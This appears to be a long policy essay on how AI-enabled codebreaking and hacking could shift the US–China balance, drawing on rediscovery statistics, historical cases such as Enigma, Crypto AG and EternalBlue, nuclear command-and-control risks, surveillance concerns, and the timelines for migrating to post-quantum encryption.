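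A company can copy an American model's abilities without breaking into anything, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the replies. This is known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at developing attacks, since there is no answer to copy when the American model refuses to write one. Distillation probably narrows the gap in general ability faster than the gap in hacking, and it can't reveal a secret codebreaking method unless the model will describe that method to a customer.

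A company that publishes its model's weights gives up its lead immediately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of extra safety tests and then published them. Since then, anyone has been able to use the model without asking Z.ai. If a Chinese company that routinely publishes its weights overtook the Americans, its lead might last only until the next release. Open release also helps criminals and smaller states. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that somebody had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

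GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a laboratory can catch up by its own efforts. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, and launched it about two months later. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the American government's test, while Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. Differences in how the two tests were set up may explain some of the improvement, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

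### The odds of rediscovery

A rival that has built a similar model may find the same flaws without stealing anything. Two studies from before the current wave of AI estimated how often separate parties find the same flaw independently.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-days that a private group had collected and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such a collection in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) looked at reports of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that somebody independently rediscovers 15 to 20 percent within a year.

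The studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Many people search popular browsers at once, so they find the same flaws more often. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed any that Chinese intelligence kept secret. Its figure of 5.7 percent may therefore be too low for a contest between governments.

If the chance of rediscovery is a constant r per year, the chance that a secret is still exclusive after t years is (1 − r)^t. At 5.7 percent per year, the chance that it is still exclusive after five years is 0.943^5, or about 75 percent. The last two rows of the table use invented rates to show the effect of faster rediscovery.

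| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Still exclusive after one year | Still exclusive after five years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 11.8 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 1 year |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.003% | 4 months |

An agency that knows of many secret flaws can still have useful ones after others discover some of them. If it starts with ten and others find 20 percent of the remaining ones each year, it can expect to have about three left to itself after five years, and one may be enough to get into the network it cares about.

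AI probably raises the rate at which the two countries find the same flaws, because both search more thoroughly. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and China finds 50 of them in a year. The chance that it finds any particular flaw the US has kept secret is 5 percent. If AI lets China find 500, the chance is 50 percent. In reality some flaws are easier to find, and both countries will tend to find those first, which increases the overlap.

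Codebreaking already shows signs of this. Two companies' models produced attacks on HAWK, and two Claude models found the same attack on SpoC, although models from one company are likely to work in similar ways. AI also lets more people search for attacks. Lukasz Olejnik, a computer scientist without a doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, writes that it has helped him generate and test ideas for attacks on lattice-based systems, and that some of them worked.

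A better model may find flaws that a weaker one can't. An American agency could keep those flaws secret and disclose the rest. This would work for a while, but if Chinese models reached the same level four months later, they could start finding the secret flaws too. To keep its advantage, the agency would need a steady supply of new flaws from a model that stayed ahead.

Rates for software flaws are a poor guide to mathematical discoveries, for which there are only a few examples. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly devised a version of RSA in 1973, and American academics invented it independently four years later. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders published it about 16 years later. Very few people worked on cryptography in the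 1970s, and they didn't have AI, so it would be surprising if such a secret lasted 16 years today, although a really strange idea might still last for several.

### What a country could do in four months

Supporters of racing can accept all this and reply that a short lead is enough. In four months, a country that could break encryption could read its rival's most important stored messages, and it would still know what they said after the rival caught up. If it could break into networks, it could also leave hidden ways back in. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, without needing advanced AI.

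This is a good argument, but it is stronger if an agency already knows which recordings came from a foreign ministry than if it has to look through everything. Suppose breaking one recorded connection takes an hour on one machine, and the agency has 10,000 machines. In four months it could open about 29 million connections, a tiny fraction of the world's traffic, because modern websites use a new key for each connection.

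Planted access is more useful in a later war or crisis, but it has to be maintained because defenders replace machines, change passwords and search for intruders. Within months, their AI may be as good as the AI used to break in. If they find one backdoor, they are likely to look for others.

Four months is too short for most of the larger plans. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War assumed a lead of one to three years, and his six-month pause for safety would use up a four-month lead and leave China two months ahead. A longer lead might be possible if export controls held and the laboratories became much harder to steal from. But anyone who relies on a longer lead has to explain why the gap in hacking, which AISI found had narrowed since 2025, would start to widen and keep widening.

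## What past codebreaking advantages gave their holders

The value of a codebreaking lead depends on what its holder can do with it, and governments have had such leads before. The British read German military messages for much of the Second World War. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a company that sold cipher machines to other governments. The NSA spent years breaking into Windows computers through a flaw it had kept from Microsoft. All of them learned a great deal, but only while their targets carried on as before, which limited how they could use what they learned.

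### Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotors changed the code after every letter. Polish mathematicians first broke it in the 1930s, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on their work. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

Hinsley (1992) writes in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that ULTRA contributed nothing until the spring of 1941, although Bletchley had been reading some German messages regularly for a year. Until then, the British had lacked both secure ways to get the information to commanders and people who knew how to use it.

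The clearest gains came at sea. German submarines sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941. Bletchley then broke the naval version of Enigma, so the British could steer convoys around the submarines, and sinkings fell to 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships.

On land, Ultra sometimes made little difference to who won. In May 1941 the British knew the full German plan for invading Crete and still lost the island, though German losses were heavy. The historian John Keegan later used Crete to argue that foreknowledge is no substitute for force. Hinsley himself credits the British victory at El Alamein in 1942 less to Ultra than to an advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

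Historians also disagree about how far Ultra shortened the war. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) estimated at least two years and probably four, because he thought the Allies could not otherwise have landed in Normandy before 1946. But the Soviet army was already driving the Germans back by the time of the Normandy landings, and the United States had an atomic bomb by July 1945. Either might have ended the war without a landing. Hinsley himself called this sort of reasoning "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one", and the four-year estimate is much less certain than the figure of 350 ships.

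To hide their codebreaking, the British often sent an aircraft to fly over an enemy supply ship before attacking it, so that the crew would think the aircraft had found them. But the Germans could react to their losses without suspecting their ciphers. When too many of Rommel's supply ships sank, the Germans moved aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean, which for a time cancelled out the benefit of reading the shipping messages.

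The German navy also interrupted the codebreaking without knowing that Bletchley Park was reading its messages. In February 1942 its submarines in the Atlantic began using a version of Enigma with an extra rotor, partly as a precaution, and Bletchley could not read it until December. Sinkings on the convoy routes rose sharply that autumn.

The Allies' lead in codebreaking did not keep their own messages safe. From January to June 1942, the Germans read the enciphered reports of the American military attaché in Cairo, and Rommel learned from them what the British were doing.

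### Crypto AG

DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in 1970 and jointly ran Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. They sold other governments machines with weaknesses that American and German codebreakers could exploit.

More than 120 countries bought Crypto machines. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on internal histories from the CIA and West Germany's BND. At times, including in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The two agencies also shared millions of dollars in profits from selling the machines to the governments they spied on.

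But neither the Soviet Union nor China was ever a customer. The scheme worked best against countries that could not make their own good machines. A general method for solving the elliptic-curve problem would also work against China's own SM2, which relies on the same mathematics, but a rival that distrusts foreign equipment is still the hardest target.

The owners had to stop their own employees from fixing the machines' weaknesses. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had visited Damascus to deal with complaints and apparently repaired the machines. The chief executive fired him, according to The News' *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint of part of Miller's article. The CIA was furious because Frutiger had guessed the secret and was more dangerous as an aggrieved former employee than he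 had been on the payroll.

Using the intelligence in public was riskier still. After a bomb killed American soldiers in a Berlin discotheque in 1986, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran, which also used Crypto machines, grew suspicious. In 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing of the scheme, and held him for nine months. The BND sold its share soon afterwards.

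The CIA continued the operation until 2018, however. Some customers cancelled contracts after the arrest, but others kept buying, and Miller reports that Iran was among them. Changing every embassy's equipment is expensive, and officials may prefer to believe that they don't need to. A codebreaking advantage can therefore continue even after its targets become suspicious.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to act on what it learns. Crypto's customers included Argentina's military dictatorship, which killed thousands of its own citizens. An American official who confronted the generals with details from their messages would have put the operation at risk.

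### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It let an intruder take over a computer without the owner clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years, and former officials described the results as extraordinary.

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools.

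In May, a program called WannaCry used it to spread between computers, locking their files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. The British health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The United States blamed North Korea.

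NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence released it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from companies in Ukraine to their offices abroad. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, which would make it the most expensive cyberattack to that point.

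The NSA was responsible for only part of this damage. Anyone who had installed Microsoft's patch was safe from WannaCry, and NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords. But even if EternalBlue accounted for only a tenth of NotPetya's damage, that would be $1 billion. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been open to attack. It is up to the government's disclosure process to decide whether the intelligence was worth the harm, and outsiders don't have the information to judge.

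Others besides the thieves may have obtained the agency's tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some of them by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after seeing the NSA use them in an attack, a risk that doesn't arise when a codebreaker only intercepts messages.

### Why a secret capability makes a poor threat

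A government can gain a great deal from a weapon without using it, if its rivals know about it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why this works well for nuclear weapons and badly for hacking. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because the United States couldn't stop them all even after counting them. But a hacking tool usually stops working once the target knows enough about it. Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and software makers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

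If the United States threatened to shut down the Chinese navy's command network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would want proof. Without details, the threat would sound like a bluff, but the details would show Chinese engineers what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and conclude that hacking is more useful for winning a conflict than for making threats beforehand.

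Hacking ability can sometimes help a country deter or coerce others. A reputation for skilled hacking may discourage attacks in general, as it probably did for the United States after Stuxnet became public. If the target can't remove an intruder quickly, the attacker can also reveal the intrusion and make demands while it still has access. But the target can go back on any concession once it has repaired its systems.

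A cyber threat may fail to change an opponent's plans even if the opponent doesn't doubt it. War on the Rocks describes a wargame in which cyber threats did less than nuclear ones to make players change their plans. Its designers concluded that players saw the two kinds of threat differently, not that they doubted the cyber capability.

A mathematical break would suffer less from the commitment problem than a software flaw would. The United States could prove its ability without revealing the method by asking China to generate an elliptic-curve key and then recovering it. China would know what to replace, but replacing it everywhere would take years. However, China could protect its most important military links first by delivering keys by hand, so the threat would soon lose much of its military value.

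A government can bargain better with a secret capability if it keeps that capability secret. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's instructions and learned that Japan would settle for six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, although it was asking for seven. The Americans held out for six and got it. Herbert Yardley, who had run the codebreaking office, described this in a 1931 book, which infuriated the Japanese and led them to strengthen their codes.

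### Hacking nuclear command and control

The commitment problem is most dangerous if the target is a rival's nuclear command and control. This system consists of the sensors that warn of an attack, the places from which leaders can order a launch, the forces themselves and the communications between them. An intruder might blind the sensors, block a genuine order or send a false one.

Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme known from documents that reached East German intelligence. It included plans to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) warns that American nuclear forces may themselves be far more vulnerable than policymakers realise, while the country is modernising many of their systems.

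If Chinese leaders thought they had a 90 percent chance of being able to retaliate after an American attack, but American hackers had secretly cut it to 10 percent, both governments might stand firm in a crisis because each would expect the other to give way. If both believed the same figure, one side would be cautious, the Americans at 90 percent or the Chinese at 10 percent. The Americans couldn't correct the Chinese leaders' mistake without losing their advantage.

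Gartzke and Lindsay work through what happens if the target finds out.

| State of the target's nuclear command system | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|
| No intruder, and the target suspects nothing | Both sides judge the balance correctly, and deterrence holds |
| An intruder the target doesn't know about | Both sides stand firm, with a high risk of war |
| An intruder the target has found but can't remove in time | The target may give way, or may launch while it can |
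| An intruder the target has found and removed | The balance is restored, but the target now expects the worst of its rival |

The paper also covers false alarms, in which a target thinks it has found an intruder who was never there. Secrecy could also cause trouble with allies, since a Japanese government that didn't know why Washington was so confident might think the United States was being reckless.

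*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested some of these ideas in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team ran a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. Some teams had a way to disable the rival's nuclear command, some learned that the rival could disable theirs, some were in both positions and some were in neither. In the more violent of two scenarios, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

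In that scenario, 21 percent of the teams that had only the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of those that had both the exploit and the weakness. No other team did. Players who had only the weakness mostly said it made them more careful, contrary to the common fear that vulnerable countries will shoot first. But some teams responded to a weakness by letting junior commanders launch or by automating the decision, which would make an accidental war more likely.

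Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so chance may explain part of the difference. The players also knew that nobody would die. The results on hacking rest on more cases. In the violent scenario, over 80 percent of the teams with an exploit used it, and about 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues had described the exploit and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players trusted the exploit more than they feared the weakness. A government whose AI had just solved Zero Energy, the British test network, might make the same mistake about a rival's real network.

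The danger depends on which countries are involved. Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a strong country facing a much weaker one, such as the United States facing North Korea, but they also consider the United States and China a dangerous pair. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes China's small arsenal as particularly easy to disable, though China has been enlarging it, which should make this harder. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the danger also depends on the network's design, including how centralised it is and whether it shares equipment with conventional forces.

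Breaking public-key encryption would probably not let anyone send a launch order, because governments can distribute nuclear codes physically. But it might help an attacker get into a supplier's computers or forge an update for a warning system. Gartzke and Lindsay think the overall risk of nuclear war from such hacking is tiny, but that even a slight increase matters because the result could be so terrible.

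### Intelligence that calms a crisis

Knowing more about a rival can also prevent a war. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American analysts had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers, which made the case for a panicked build-up much weaker.

Intelligence can also reveal that a rival is frightened. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that some in Moscow feared a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was, but his reports helped persuade Western leaders that Soviet fears were genuine. An agency that could read Chinese military messages might spot a similar misunderstanding within hours, without needing a well-placed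 spy.

This is a good reason to want the capability, and it applies to both countries. If Chinese officials could read American messages and saw that nobody was planning an attack, Americans might be safer too.

Both superpowers had satellites and knew that the other did, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with each other's. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped to keep the peace. Codebreaking lacks that openness, because no government would knowingly keep using a broken cipher to reassure its rival. It therefore gives one side an advantage the other doesn't know about. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that such secret knowledge can cause wars, because a government that learns how to win has more reason to fight. For example, a decrypted message showing that a Chinese missile unit is only on exercise may also show where the unit is, which would help the United States attack it.

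A rival that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to do damage, because the methods are much the same. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests that states may use hacking to relieve tensions in calmer periods, but that in an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, they may be tempted to use their best cyber weapons early and by surprise. Reading a rival's messages is therefore most likely to calm a crisis if the reader can do it without breaking into the rival's network and doesn't plan to strike first.

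### What would be different with AI

Past codebreakers often had more messages than they could read. Bletchley employed about 9,000 people at its peak and still had to choose which messages to work on. Reading a billion messages at a minute each would keep roughly that many people busy for a year. If an AI could screen a message for a thousandth of a cent, screening the same billion would cost $10,000. AI may therefore remove this limit even if it breaks no new ciphers.

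Speed would also change the value of intelligence. For part of the 1942 desert campaign, Bletchley took at least a week to decrypt the German army's messages, too long for them to be of much use in battle. In June it cut the delay to about a day, and Hinsley thinks the intelligence then helped to stop Rommel from reaching Cairo. An AI might find, translate and summarise an important message in seconds. But a target with its own AI might notice sooner that its rival always seemed to know its plans.

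Enigma was a German machine, so the British could leave its flaws unfixed without endangering British banks. Crypto AG sold mainly to governments, Miller told Fresh Air. EternalBlue is a closer comparison to AI that defeats encryption, because the NSA left open a flaw in software that American hospitals and companies used. A broken public-key algorithm would be harder to fix, though, because Microsoft had a patch ready before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and nobody could repair elliptic curves in a month.

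In all three historical cases, a government controlled the secret from the start. Thousands of people at Bletchley had signed the Official Secrets Act, and the public learned little about Ultra until the 1970s. In 2026, the companies made the discoveries and then told the government, according to an NSA statement quoted by ITPro. CBS News notes that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so it now also answers to outside shareholders. A government could classify such a discovery or pay for silence, but people outside its control would already know about it.

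### Allies and citizens

A government that could read all encrypted traffic would probably read its allies' messages as well as its enemies'. The Guardian (2020) reports that the CIA and the BND used Crypto AG's encryption machines to eavesdrop on both. According to Miller, the West Germans were often aghast at how eagerly the Americans spied on allies. They had reason to be, since Germany later said that the US may have monitored Chancellor Merkel's phone.

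Spying on allies can help in trade talks, and allies do it to the United States too, but it also has drawbacks. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. If allies learned that Washington had found a way to break everyone's encryption and kept it secret, they would have a strong reason to buy their equipment elsewhere and share less intelligence.

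Americans have also been targets. From 1945 to 1975, in a programme called SHAMROCK, telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of most telegrams entering or leaving the United States. The agency searched them for names on a watch list, which came to include Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and two senators. A Senate investigation exposed the programme, and in 1978 Congress required warrants from a special court for much of this kind of surveillance.

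At SHAMROCK's height, analysts selected about 150,000 messages a month to read. With AI, an agency could read everyone's messages. Suppose it screened 300 million people for 3,000 who were planning violence, using a system that was right 99.9 percent of the time. It would flag nearly all of the 3,000 and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be planning violence. Investigators would have to look into the private lives of the innocent people too.

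The need for secrecy would also weaken the courts' ability to check such a programme, because defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. If prosecutors admitted that their evidence came from a broken cipher, criminals and foreign governments would stop using that cipher. In 2013 Reuters reported that American drug agents who received secret intelligence tips were told to construct a different account of how their investigations began.

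The Chinese government can already demand messages from the companies that run the country's most popular apps, so a codebreaking AI would change less for people who use those apps. It would matter far more to the lawyers, journalists and activists who rely on encrypted foreign services because they don't trust Chinese ones. They would be among the first to suffer if an American agency kept a break secret and China stole it.

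## How quickly encryption can be replaced

A stolen codebreaking method would do little harm to lawyers, journalists, banks, hospitals or armies if the systems they rely on had already moved to encryption it couldn't break. Browsers have moved quickly, but a power company that buys a controller with elliptic-curve signatures this year may still depend on them in the 2040s.

### What has to change

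An organisation first has to find out where it uses encryption. A hospital may have it in its website, its staff badges, its scanners and the software its suppliers use to repair those scanners remotely. In November 2025 the Pentagon told all its components to list every form of cryptography they use. According to MeriTalk, the lists must cover weapons, cloud services, mobile devices, drones, door-entry systems and industrial controls.

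People who search for encryption by hand are likely to miss some of it. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to civilian agencies, recommends tools that scan source code for cryptographic functions and watch networks to see which algorithms machines use. Much of the software belongs to suppliers, so customers also have to ask them what encryption it uses. In November 2026, the NSA and its American and Australian partners published a list of questions for suppliers (NSA, 2026).

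Engineers then have to change the software at both ends of each connection. In the bank example, the laptop and the bank's server must both support ML-KEM to agree on a key with it. The bank also needs a certificate with a post-quantum signature. The company that issues the certificate must be able to create that signature, and the browser must be able to check it.

Some equipment has cryptography that can't be updated. When a router starts, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in a chip. That program checks the signature on the rest of the router's software, often with a public key that is also fixed in the chip. If the program can check only RSA signatures, no update can add another kind, and the owner has to buy a new router. This is why the NSA wants buyers to deal with firmware signatures first.

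For signing firmware, the NSA recommends two schemes, LMS and XMSS (Stern, 2026). They rely only on the functions that produce a file's fingerprint, so they would remain secure if lattice-based schemes were broken, and would work even in Minicrypt. However, each private key can sign only a limited number of files, and a manufacturer that accidentally reuses part of a key may enable an attacker to forge its signature. The schemes therefore suit a company that signs a few updates a year but not a busy web server.

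### Why browsers moved before factories

The key exchange was the easiest part to change. When the laptop connects to the bank, it lists the methods it supports and the bank's server picks one. A browser maker can add ML-KEM to that list in an overnight update. If the server doesn't support ML-KEM yet, the two machines use elliptic curves as before and the customer notices nothing. A handful of companies make most browsers, and networks such as Cloudflare handle traffic for many websites, so a few engineers could change billions of connections.

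Cloudflare has offered post-quantum key exchange by default since 2022. In April 2026, more than 65 percent of human traffic to Cloudflare used it, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. By December, 73 percent of browser connections used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

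That covers only the first part of the journey, and somebody who wants to read the traffic can record whichever part is weaker. Cloudflare often fetches a page from the website owner's computer, known as the origin server, and only 18 percent of origin servers support post-quantum encryption. If every request went to an origin server, and upgraded browsers were no more likely than others to visit upgraded sites, only about 13 percent of requests would have post-quantum protection for the whole journey. The true share could be higher, because Cloudflare answers many requests from its own stored copies and large sites may have upgraded first.

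Comparable figures for factories or government offices are hard to find. In February 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that most Dutch government organisations were not prepared, according to *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a survey by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA.

Signatures on the web are being replaced more slowly, partly because the post-quantum ones are so large. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A browser typically receives five signatures and two public keys when it connects to a website. With ML-DSA, these total nearly 15 kilobytes, enough to slow the connection noticeably.

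Cloudflare plans to avoid this with Merkle Tree Certificates. The certificate issuer arranges a million certificates in a tree of fingerprints and signs only the top fingerprint, which browsers can download in advance. A website proves that its certificate is in the tree by sending about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes. Cloudflare expects these connections to be at least as fast as today's.

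Companies also had a good reason to leave signatures until later, since a forger can't impersonate a bank in a conversation that has already ended. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* explains that signatures became the main concern after researchers lowered estimates of the effort a quantum computer would need to break elliptic curves. If such a machine could exist by 2029, little time is left to replace anything that still accepts the old signatures.

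Industrial equipment will take even longer to change, because its owners expect it to last for decades and can't easily switch it off. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants to move air traffic control to post-quantum cryptography, but it has to deal with old infrastructure, incompatible systems and doubts about what its suppliers can do, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon is looking for software that would protect its systems without new hardware, and wants it in use by the end of 2029. Some equipment can probably be updated this way. Cloudflare has already added ML-KEM to links between company offices without special hardware, according to InfoQ's *Standardizing Post-Quantum IPsec* (2026). But a software update can't replace a signature check that is fixed in a chip.

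### The American deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. It gives quantum computers as the reason for hurrying and doesn't mention AI. Vought issued his instructions two days later. The military and intelligence networks known as national security systems have their own rules, summarised by ExecutiveGov, and neither document sets the dates for them.

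| American government systems | What must happen | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commercial equipment for national security systems | Support post-quantum algorithms | From 2027 | ExecutiveGov |
| Old national security systems that can't run those algorithms | Go out of service | By 2030 | ExecutiveGov |
| Civilian agencies' most important systems | Use post-quantum key exchange | End of 2030 | White House |
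| The same systems | Use post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 | White House |
| Civilian agencies' other systems | Finish the move | 2035 | Vought |

The last date is flexible, because Vought lets agencies take into account the risk and which products suppliers offer. National security systems also have until 2035 to complete the migration, under a presidential memorandum cited in Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

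On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of those systems to speed up immediately. The steps MeriTalk lists are to record which algorithms the systems depend on, write the new ones into purchase contracts, plan to replace hardware that can't switch to them, and report whatever remains vulnerable. Operators should also make sure their systems have enough spare memory and processing power to run a different algorithm later.

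Private companies own most of what Americans rely on every day, and the executive order sets no deadline for banks or power stations. It only directs federal agencies to help the owners of critical infrastructure make plans. Regulators have until mid-December to propose a rule requiring certain government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The joint statement of 2 December named finance, energy and healthcare among the critical sectors but gave no timetable, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

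Large suppliers may affect the pace of replacement more than the government does. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among the companies that backed the warning and said they were helping others upgrade, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears mount*. If these companies upgrade their cloud services, thousands of customers will get much of the benefit without doing most of the work themselves.

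### Britain, the large networks and China

Britain's NCSC wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish replacing their encryption by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Australia is aiming for 2030. The companies that run the largest networks are trying to move faster than most governments. Google is aiming for 2029, and Cloudflare announced in December that it would introduce its new certificates in 2027, about two years earlier than planned.

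China's published plans are further behind, because it hasn't yet chosen its algorithms. Its open competition accepted proposals until 30 June 2026, and cryptographers are still testing them. In its latest survey update, in February 2026, GSMA described China as starting to plan and gave no date for finishing.

NIST finished its first standards in 2024, almost seven years after submissions closed in 2017. At that pace, China would have its standards in early 2033 and could only then begin replacing equipment on a large scale. China will probably be quicker, since its cryptographers can learn from NIST's competition and use AI to help reject bad designs. Chinese companies could also use ML-KEM in the meantime, and because the Chinese government can give orders to banks and telephone companies, it may install new encryption faster than the United States.

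China's government may still think the delay is worthwhile. Trump's order directs American diplomats to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms, and after the Snowden disclosures, Chinese officials might reasonably prefer algorithms chosen by their own country's cryptographers. South Korea, an American ally, has also chosen its own algorithms.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised the rule described in the first section. Under this rule, some data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret (X) plus the years needed to migrate to new encryption (Y) exceed the years until the current encryption is broken (Z).

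Suppose a ministry sends files that must stay secret for 20 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption. It will send the last file under the old encryption in year 8, and that file must stay secret until year 28. The ministry is therefore safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for 28 years, until 2054. The table shows how many years of required secrecy a file loses if an adversary has recorded it and can break the encryption sooner.

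| Years until a break (Z) | File sent today | Last old-style file, 8-year migration | Last old-style file, 4-year migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

People planning for quantum computers can hope to see the break coming, because researchers publish how many quantum bits their machines have and how many errors the machines make. Cloudflare charts this progress, with a line marking the point at which RSA could be broken. Progress towards a mathematical break can't be charted this way. An AI might find a fast method for solving the elliptic-curve problem tomorrow, or may already have found one, and its owner might say nothing. Z could therefore be zero without the ministry knowing.

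If Z is zero, X + Y is always greater than Z, so the ministry can no longer use the inequality to work out how long it can wait. But the length of the migration still determines how much it loses. An adversary could read every file as the ministry sent it until the migration finished, which would take eight years in one case and four in the other. The faster migration would halve the number of exposed files, though it wouldn't protect any sent before it finished.

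A more realistic planner might assume a small chance each year that the encryption is broken, instead of picking a date. At 2 percent a year, the chance that somebody can read the ministry's last file under the old encryption while it still matters is 43 percent with an eight-year migration and 38 percent with a four-year one. Halving the migration time lowers the risk only modestly because most of the risk comes after the file has left the ministry.

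The danger from forged signatures, by contrast, ends when the migration is complete. The chance of a break before then is 15 percent if the migration takes eight years and 8 percent if it takes four, so moving twice as fast roughly halves the risk. But if a controller that can't be updated stays in service for 20 years, its migration takes 20 years, however fast the rest of the organisation moves.

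### What migration can't repair

Replacing encryption doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A ministry can re-encrypt its own copy of a file, but the adversary's copy keeps the old encryption. If the ministry finished replacing its encryption at the end of 2030, any 20-year secrets it sent just before then would stay sensitive until the end of 2050.

The owner of recorded data can sometimes make the recording less useful. A bank can change its customers' passwords, and an intelligence agency that fears for an informant can move him abroad. But a patient can't change her medical history, and an air force can't cheaply redesign an aircraft because a rival may one day read the plans.

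Recordings of encrypted traffic also differ in value to an attacker. Anyone who recorded a post-quantum browser connection in 2023 would have to break both the new algorithm and the old one to read it.

### If the replacements have a weakness too

Most of these plans rely on lattices. The NSA's list for national security systems has one method for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM-1024, and one for general-purpose signatures, ML-DSA-87. Both use structured lattices, which Anthropic's November quantum attack exploits, though that attack is impractical. A country could spend eight years moving to lattices, and someone could then find a better attack.

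The NSA still recommends lattice-based algorithms. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), took that as a rebuke to people who were celebrating the algorithms' supposed failure. He is probably right that the NSA still trusts them, because it would be reckless to move classified networks to an algorithm it expected to fail, but the agency can only judge the attacks it knows about.

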